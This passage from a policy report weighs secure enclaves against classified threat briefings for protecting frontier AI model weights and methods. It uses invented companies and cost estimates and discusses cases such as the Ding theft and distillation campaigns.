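This protection would have required Google to keep its chip and data-centre documents inside, although many engineers probably need them. It also wouldn't have covered what Ding remembered. When the head of the start-up asked him about confidentiality, Ding replied that once he had left the job, the rules applied to documents but not to knowledge.

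A thief may not be able to rebuild a system this complicated from memory. A defence expert testified that nobody could plausibly rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents at issue. If that is right, a thief with no documents would do even worse, and keeping the files inside would be well worth the trouble.

#### The sentence

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

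Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (Rosen, 2026) reports that even this exceeded the guideline range of zero to six months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

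Larkfield shouldn't count on the ten-year maximum sentence to deter anyone. It should also worry that a theft this clumsy went unnoticed for more than a year at a company with Google's resources.

### Tampered components and sabotage

A briefing may be most valuable when a foreign service has altered a product before Larkfield buys it. If only a few chips were altered, random testing would probably miss them. If NSA said which batch to suspect, Larkfield could test every chip in it. The enclave would limit the damage in the meantime, because a tampered chip couldn't send much data out.

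Software is easier to tamper with than hardware. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even weak attackers could plant malicious code in the free software that AI companies use, whereas altering hardware usually requires access to a factory or a supplier. For the highest level of protection, the RAND researchers suggest buying equipment for different projects through separate channels, so that one compromised supplier can't affect them all.

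Sabotage doesn't require access to the computers. Gladstone heard about an attack on a single component that would have shut down an AI data centre for months if it had succeeded. It estimates that one type of attack costing $20,000 could disable a $2 billion site for six months to a year. The evidence is second-hand, and Perrigo saw only a redacted version of the report. But the estimate is plausible because many of the parts come mainly from China and have waiting lists of several years.

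Shielded walls and signed code don't protect an electrical transformer outside the building. A spare transformer might help Larkfield more than any other security purchase of the same price. The enclave could make sabotage more damaging, because the SL5 draft confines each Weight Enclave to one building and Larkfield couldn't quickly move a training run elsewhere.

SCIF-style walls would not stop a military attack either. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Brookings lists defences such as underground construction and anti-drone jamming, but warns that they are expensive and may fail against a sustained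 attack. A few days' warning would have let customers copy their data and move their work to other regions.

### Distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. The accounts were detectable as a group because they sent huge numbers of similar questions about the same few skills.

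The distillers also adapted quickly. MiniMax, which accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Resellers helped by spreading the questions across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of ordinary customers.

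A classified briefing would probably have added little, because Anthropic found the evidence in its own records. It traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical data, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. The government's main warning was also unclassified. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies: the three Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies let anyone share the advisory, so Larkfield's whole engineering team could read it. A classified briefing could still be useful if it identified a reseller that Larkfield had missed.

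An enclave doesn't help either, since distillers need only the answers that customers buy. Larkfield would do better to check who its customers are, look for patterns across accounts, and exchange warning signs with its competitors. However, Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that distillers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Larkfield may see nothing unusual in those conversations, since real customers could have had them for ordinary reasons.

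### Models that run at many sites

Distillation is part of a larger deployment problem. A company can't keep a model inside an enclave and also sell it to millions of people. RAND's 2024 report on model weights divided a model's life into five settings, and an enclave suits only the first three.

| Setting | Where the weights are | Does Larkfield's enclave protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One cluster | Yes, including the unfinished copies |
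| Research | The same cluster | Yes, but the work is slower |
| Use by Larkfield's own staff | The same site | Yes, if the answers fit through the capped link |
| Public service | Many data centres, often owned by partners | No |
| A customer's own site | The customer's computers | No |

Companies spread a public model across many sites because users get faster answers from a nearby data centre. Brookings points out that training depends much less on location, so Larkfield can put the enclave wherever it finds enough land and power.

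Suppose Larkfield's model runs at 30 sites, each with an independent 1% chance of theft per year. The chance of at least one theft in a given year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If Larkfield replaced one site with a perfect enclave, the chance would fall only to about 25%. A thief needs only one copy and will look for the weakest site.

That site may belong to a partner, as it reportedly did in the Mistral leak. If the partner is abroad, its government may also have legal powers to demand data or change how the site works. Larkfield's enclave in Texas can't help with any of this, but a briefing could help if an agency knew that a foreign service had someone inside the partner's building, and if Larkfield's contract let it withdraw the weights at short notice.

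The enclave protects a new model until its release. If Larkfield finishes training in January and starts selling the model in July, a thief who wants it before July has to get past the enclave, but after that can try one of the ordinary sites. Those six months could matter a great deal if the model has dangerous abilities that Larkfield hasn't yet learned to control. The enclave also keeps protecting anything Larkfield never releases, such as a version of the model without safety training.

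### Methods held in code, documents and memory

Guarding the weights leaves most of Larkfield's algorithmic secrets exposed, because a single method can be in code, a shared document and several people's heads at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that how hard a method is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can work it out from the finished product. Google's documents were relatively easy to protect, since few people could memorise a whole computing system, but a new way of wording prompts is hard to protect because it takes only a few sentences to explain.

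The RAND researchers found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to protect, so Larkfield can't assume that its best ideas are also its bulkiest. Some methods lose their value within weeks because competitors discover them independently, while others stay valuable for years. An enclave that takes years to build suits only the second kind.

Many of the 44 attack routes on the researchers' list are more dangerous for methods than for weights. A camera pointed at a whiteboard can record a diagram of a method, but not 2 terabytes of weights. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could use several of the routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. A building secure against state attackers can't protect a method that a researcher has also left in an unprotected online folder.

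On RAND's five-level scale for methods, each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Typical additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that looks for intruders on important devices |
| 2 | Most professional hackers working alone | Encrypted devices, sharing only with teams that need the method, and exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, and monitoring for data leaving the company |
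| 4 | Most state operations | Air-gapped networks, soundproof and shielded rooms, and strict travel rules |
| 5 | Most top-priority state operations | Cleared staff, no remote work, and nobody in more than one of the top compartments |

An enclave provides much of the equipment for levels 4 and 5, but these levels also depend on dividing knowledge among the staff. If Larkfield let all 200 researchers read everything on one protected network, a single spy could learn every method. If it divided them into compartments, a researcher with a better way to clean data might never meet the colleague who needed it for a training method. Feynman's experience at Los Alamos suggests that such divisions could slow the work considerably.

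AI tools can undo the divisions between teams. A coding assistant that has read all of Larkfield's code might suggest one team's secret method to someone on another. Larkfield should therefore give each assistant only the access its user has. At level 4, the RAND researchers would also ban assistants that run on outside computers.

The levels rest on the judgement of 20 experts, only one of whom listed AI research as an area of expertise. They broadly agreed on the first two levels and the danger from insiders, but disagreed about physical measures. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered shielding and soundproofing essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money. Larkfield could adopt the first two levels without settling that disagreement, and should do so whether or not it builds an enclave.

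### When a warning is worth more than a wall

A warning can be worth more than an enclave if most copies of the model are outside the enclave and the company usually acts on warnings. The probabilities here are invented. Suppose Larkfield has a 10% chance each year of losing the weights of its best model to theft, and a theft would cost it $1 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million a year.

The enclave prevents 80% of thefts aimed at copies inside it, so it is worth $80 million a year while the model stays inside. Once the model is on sale, perhaps only a tenth of the theft risk is to the copy inside. The enclave then prevents 80% of that tenth, or 8% of all thefts, and is worth $8 million a year.

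A warning prevents a theft only if three things happen. An agency has to learn of the attack and tell Larkfield in time, which happens in 30% of cases. Larkfield then has to act, which it does 80% of the time, and the action has to work, which it does 70% of the time. All three happen in 16.8% of cases, so the warnings are worth $16.8 million a year. If Larkfield acted on only 10% of them, they would be worth $2.1 million.

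| Protection | Thefts prevented | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, with the model kept inside | 80% | $80 million |
| Enclave, with the model on sale | 8% | $8 million |
| Warnings, if Larkfield acts on 80% | 16.8% | $16.8 million |
| Warnings, if Larkfield acts on 10% | 2.1% | $2.1 million |

Once the model is on sale, warnings are worth more than the enclave if Larkfield acts on at least 38% of them. While the model stays inside, the enclave is worth more even if Larkfield acts on every warning, because doing so would prevent only 21% of thefts.

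Costs narrow that gap. The reading room costs less than $0.7 million a year, which leaves Larkfield a net gain of about $16 million. The enclave costs at least $60 million a year, which leaves a net gain of at most $20 million, even with the model inside. If the enclave cost more than about $64 million a year, Larkfield would gain more from the reading room.

Larkfield can change the chance of acting more easily than any other number. Google acted on its tip in about an hour. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone about a much slower response to a flaw that could have let a foreign government steal weights. Staff had reported it on the company's internal chat, the researcher said, but it went unfixed for months. OpenAI told Perrigo that such claims appeared outdated. If the researcher's account is right, a secret warning about the same flaw might have made no difference, because the company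 already knew.

Acting on every warning also costs money. If Larkfield stopped its training cluster for a weekend because of a false alarm, it would waste $2 million to $4 million of computing. Five to nine such weekends a year would cancel out the whole $16.8 million.

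## Deciding what to build and in what order

Larkfield could build a reading room, an enclave, both or neither. Experts disagree about what should come first, mainly because they disagree about how soon models will attract the best-resourced spies and whether companies can protect such models themselves.

### The competing positions

#### Briefings before buildings

Some proposals lean toward having companies build reading rooms before enclaves, though nobody seems to have argued for that order in print. Hersman's article in War on the Rocks calls for a standing classified channel, because the June memorandum still treats partnerships as ad hoc arrangements. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence send companies threat intelligence through dedicated channels at suitable classification levels.

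Only the briefings are quick, although speed is the usual reason for wanting a reading room. Building Larkfield's own room could take two years, about as long as some much larger security projects.

A better reason to start with briefings is that they could help Larkfield decide whether it needs an enclave. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest that agencies tell AI companies whether, and how heavily, foreign states are targeting their models, so that the companies can decide how much to spend on security. One industry expert they interviewed complained that agencies share too much technical data that companies can get themselves, and too few assessments that would guide an executive. If Larkfield gets only one classified briefing, it should ask which states want its weights and how hard they are trying to get them.

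#### Enclaves now

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to start on enclaves now because buildings, chips and vetting take years to arrange. They ask companies to make sure they could work under SL5 rules, but not to do so today. Harris and Harris (2025) make the same argument more urgently in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI report. They say companies can't easily justify the spending until the military value of AI is obvious, and that by then it will be too late to redesign the chips.

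The main risk of starting early is building the wrong thing. The SL5 draft is a first version and leaves open whether a long-distance link between sites can be secure. If a company builds two sites around such a link, a later version could forbid it.

#### A government project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Harris and Harris spent a year studying how such a project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They fear that when one of these companies gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, China will quietly sabotage the company's work and copy what it needs to build superintelligence itself. They say a national project would need a new data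 centre with security designed in from the start, and operations to disrupt rival projects abroad.

Much of the Gladstone report's evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and parts of the published version are redacted. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) compares the companies' security to Swiss cheese, but it relies on the Gladstone report, so it adds little independent support. The reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic around level 3 suggest that skilled state hackers could get in, but they don't show that any have.

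The comparison with the Manhattan Project also has limits. According to AI Frontiers, the original project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked each of them. By one measure, nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China, so a new project might be unable to clear many of the people it most wanted. Those people would also have other offers, and Dean Ball, a policy researcher, predicted that top engineers would join a start-up rather than move to rural North Dakota.

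Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 wouldn't require a whole company to work in a SCIF, because most of the company's work doesn't need direct access to the full model's weights. But the SL5 draft also puts the outer research network in SCIF-style rooms, so the restrictions would affect far more people than Nevo suggests. AI Frontiers later corrected its article to say that a national project would need SL5 only if it were important enough to protect from top-priority state operations. The government could therefore run a project at a lower level, and Nevo's own programme of government-owned sites could reach SL5 without nationalising any company.

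#### Ordinary hardening

Larkfield could also improve its normal security instead of building either facility. This would protect every copy of a model, including commercial ones, and wouldn't require a sponsor. Leading companies are already doing some of this by hiring from US intelligence. Constantin quotes the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider, who thinks spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

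Nobody seems to claim that this would stop the best-resourced states, and even RAND's middle security levels call for some measures that lack detailed standards. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from levels 2 to 4 with existing standards and found several such gaps, including vetting investors and testing defences by trying to smuggle weights out.

### Who would enforce a standard

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then described four ways to govern AI security:

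| Model | Who runs it | Who has to comply | Penalty for failing | Security achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A Commerce Department regulator, under a new law | Every developer of high-risk models | Fines, suspended operations, public naming | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, through purchasing rules | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
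| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Companies that join | Loss of the certificate, public naming | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No single body | Nobody | None | Low |

Reading rooms don't need a regulator. They belong to the last model, along with intelligence sharing, government help with vetting and mock attacks by agencies. An enclave built to SL5 doesn't fit any of the four models, because even the strictest is aimed at SL3 and SL4. A law based on the strictest model would leave SL5 to companies' judgement or to a government project.

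Fines alone might not persuade a company to comply. Under the strictest model, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the violation continues, but the total can't exceed a set share of yearly revenue, such as 2%. If Larkfield had $1 billion in yearly revenue, it would pay at most $20 million, a third of the lowest estimate for running an enclave. The regulator's power to suspend training would deter it more, since three months of idle chips would cost about $100 million.

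The AI industry has no body to run the industry-led model, and Mitch and colleagues found that industry bodies in other sectors still relied on powers authorised by government. Authorisation for federal use could start soonest, because the White House could create it without a new law, but companies that don't sell to the government could ignore it.

### Comparing the timetables

The table assumes that Larkfield starts everything in January 2027 and already has a sponsor for its clearance.

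| Goal | Time needed | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings at an agency's office | Seven to nine months | August to September 2027 |
| Level 3 | About one year | Early 2028 |
| Its own reading room | About two years | Early 2029 |
| Level 4 | Two to three years | Early 2029 to early 2030 |
| Level 5, as Gekker and colleagues estimate | At least five years, with government support | 2032 or later |
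| Level 5, as the SL5 Task Force hopes | Option ready in 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 |

The two dates for level 5 don't conflict as much as they seem to, because Gekker and colleagues give a minimum estimate and the task force gives a goal. The task force began work in March 2025, and five years from then is March 2030, just inside the task force's range. The two groups also know each other's work, since the SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from Gekker and two co-authors. Larkfield should still plan around the later date, because the task force's goal depends on chip makers, builders and government all delivering on time.

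The six-month switch also depends on most of the work already being done. Six months is long enough to disconnect networks, move researchers and start signing code, but not to build shielded walls or get the average government clearance. A company that wanted cleared staff would therefore have to put them forward for clearance before it decided to switch.

#### If capable models arrive first

AI may start doing most of the research on new models before level 5 is ready. Thiergart and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, who thought AI might be one or two years away from building its own successor. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reported early signs that AI was speeding up its own development.

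Suppose a company has such a model in mid-2028 but can't reach level 5 until early 2032. If the chance of theft is 10% a year, the invented figure used earlier, the chance of at least one theft in those three and a half years is about 31%. The real chance could be higher, because this model would be more tempting than any before it.

The company could reduce this risk by having less to protect. It could keep the model off the market, hold it on one cluster, let only a few people read the weights and cap outgoing data from the first day. Isolating an ordinary building wouldn't stop a spy who reads radio signals from the street, but it would make remote theft much harder, which attackers can attempt from anywhere in the world.

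The company could also borrow a safer building. Gekker and colleagues suggest the Energy Department and its laboratories as natural partners, since they already guard nuclear materials and secrets. A finished model would be much easier to move there than a training run. If neither option were available, the company would have to choose between delaying its next training run and accepting the risk. Delay would put it at less of a disadvantage if its competitors faced the same rule.

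### Secrecy, power and competition

#### The August 2026 dispute

The White House's voluntary review of new models shows how secrecy can spread. Officials finished the framework for the review by 1 August and discussed it on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to the arrangement. The White House announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

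Officials then declined to publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the president's order of 2 June made the test and the threshold for covered models secret but didn't classify the framework itself. A White House official replied that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

Critics on the left and right objected to the White House's approach. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, attacked the testing framework's secrecy in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc". In September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework, including its standards, requirements and operational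 details, though they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

#### Outside scrutiny

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* compares AI companies with banks, whose outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. Similarly, if Larkfield's security chief approves an enclave under private rules, the public can't tell whether the site is safe or what the model inside is doing.

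Defenders of the White House said the framework was secret because of national security and because it was still changing. National security is a good reason to hide the test, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to avoid attention. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, accepted that argument for the test but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. A columnist at Semafor offered a milder defence, that officials had little to hide yet, but if that was true, publishing the framework would have done them little harm.

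Companies can protect weights without hiding the rules for protecting them. The SL5 draft is public, even though it describes defences against the world's best spies. Larkfield could publish which standard it follows, who inspects the site and how many serious incidents it has had. It should also use its reading room only for threat briefings. If officials used the same meetings to discuss new rules for AI, six cleared employees would hear about policy that their competitors and the public didn't have access to.

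#### Concentrated power

Harris and Harris support heavy security but warn that superintelligence would concentrate power in ways that existing checks and balances weren't designed for. They want something like the nuclear chain of command to prevent any one person or group from using the technology unchecked. The comparison is poor, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. A better safeguard would require several people to agree, including some who don't answer to the president or the company.

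Company enclaves pose a similar risk, because a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before outsiders learned what it could do. The White House framework may partly address this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that submitted models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed records of who used them, and Nolan adds that company employees would have limited access. But the review lasts at most 30 days, and companies can choose not to take part.

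Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do this work, where people can question it. RAND's strictest model moves in that direction. Its regulator would answer to a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and employees could report violations in confidence. Neither safeguard would require the company to reveal its weights.

#### Help for the biggest companies

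According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the White House's talks. Larger companies could therefore start preparing while the others guessed. Nolan's sources say the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That spares their developers a review, but customers may prefer a model that seems to have government approval.

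The usual reply is that rules can be lighter for small developers, but this might not help Larkfield if the rules depend on training compute. RAND's strictest model sorts developers by the computing used in training, and its illustrative top tier starts at 10²⁶ calculations. If each of Larkfield's 20,000 chips does a quadrillion useful calculations a second, a training run would cross that line in 58 days. Larkfield, with 1,500 employees, would then face the same rules as Google, so a fair system would also have to consider what a company can afford.

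The dispute is good evidence that secret rules can give large companies a head start. It is weaker evidence about enclaves, because it concerned a voluntary review and began only a few months ago.

### A decision procedure

Larkfield can decide what to build by answering five questions in order:

1. Has it finished level 3? If not, it should do that first, because the work protects every copy of the model and an enclave would need most of it anyway.
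2. Will it have a valuable model that it doesn't sell? If not, an enclave would prevent few thefts.
3. Does an agency have useful warnings, and could Larkfield act on them within a week? It can find out with tear lines and visits before it pays for a room.
4. When will it have the model, and how long will the enclave take? If the model is due in 2032 and the enclave needs five years, Larkfield has to decide in 2027.
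5. Who outside the company can inspect the site and refuse to approve it? Larkfield should settle this before construction, while saying no is still cheap.

The answers will change, so the company should also agree in advance on what would make it take the next step. These triggers are suggestions:

| Sign | Next step |
|---|---|
| A tear line helps, but the agency had to omit the most useful details | Find a sponsor and apply for a facility clearance |
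| Readers visit an agency's office most weeks | Build a reading room |
| The company expects to have a model within five years that it will use mainly in-house | Commit to a site, chips and staff vetting |
| AI systems choose and run most of its experiments | Start the six-month switch to the enclave |
| An agency reports a top-priority operation against the company | Restrict access to the weights that day and bring the next step forward |
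| The company still can't vet staff or check hardware well enough for level 5 | Ask for space at a government site |

#### Choices to make early

Larkfield can keep an enclave possible without paying for one now by making a few early choices, starting with the site. Its next data centre should have spare land for a separate building, enough power for a later model, and a lease that allows shielding and armed guards. An option on neighbouring land costs far less than an empty shielded hall.

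Chip suppliers need the longest notice. Larkfield can ask them now which of the SL5 draft's security features they plan to include, and make those features a condition of its next large order.

Staff vetting can begin with the few people who handle weights. Larkfield should also add requirements to report travel and foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs, to new employment contracts for sensitive roles. If it waits until it needs the enclave, it will have to ask hundreds of existing employees to accept new terms at once, and some may refuse.

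#### A young company with foreign backers

Larkfield is still working towards level 3 and sells its best model, and a Gulf fund owns 8% of its shares. It should finish level 3 by early 2028 and ask agencies for unclassified warnings in the meantime. If an agency will sponsor it, Larkfield should apply for a clearance now, while a board resolution may be enough to address the fund's stake. Its readers can travel to the agency's office for the first year.

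Larkfield shouldn't build an enclave yet. On the low estimates, the protected buildings and extra hardware cost about $31 million a year even if nobody uses them, so being ready three years early would cost $93 million. Once the model was inside, the enclave would save Larkfield at most $20 million a year, net of its costs. Larkfield would therefore need more than four and a half years of use to recover the $93 million.

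The cheap preparations still make sense. The most urgent is the clause that keeps weights and methods from shareholders, which Larkfield and the fund should agree on before the fund buys more shares.

#### A leading developer automating its research

Calder, a second invented company, has a one-gigawatt cluster and a new model that already runs most of the company's experiments. It keeps this model in-house. Calder has therefore reached the fourth trigger in the table before it has a site to switch to, so it can't take the steps one at a time.

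In the first month, Calder should reduce the number of people who can read the weights, disconnect the research cluster from the internet and cap how much data can leave it. At the same time, it should order what will take longest to get, which is a site, secure chips and vetting for its custodians. It should also seek a clearance and a reading room, because their cost is trivial for a company of its size and Calder needs to know whether a top-priority operation is under way.

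An enclave for the whole cluster is a harder decision. If a theft would cost Calder $50 billion and the odds are the same as Larkfield's, the enclave is worth $4 billion a year. Multiplying Larkfield's costs by twenty gives a range of $1.3 billion to $17.5 billion. The top of that range is probably too high, since the number of guards and reviewers doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips, but Calder still can't assume that enclosing everything is worthwhile. It could start by enclosing the part of the cluster that holds the in-house model, and measure the cost and delay there.

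Calder should also decide now when it would pause the model's work. It might do so if testers get weights past the cap, or if an agency finds a spy among the custodians. An outside inspector should be able to order the pause, because Calder's managers would be under the most pressure to continue when the model was most worth stealing.
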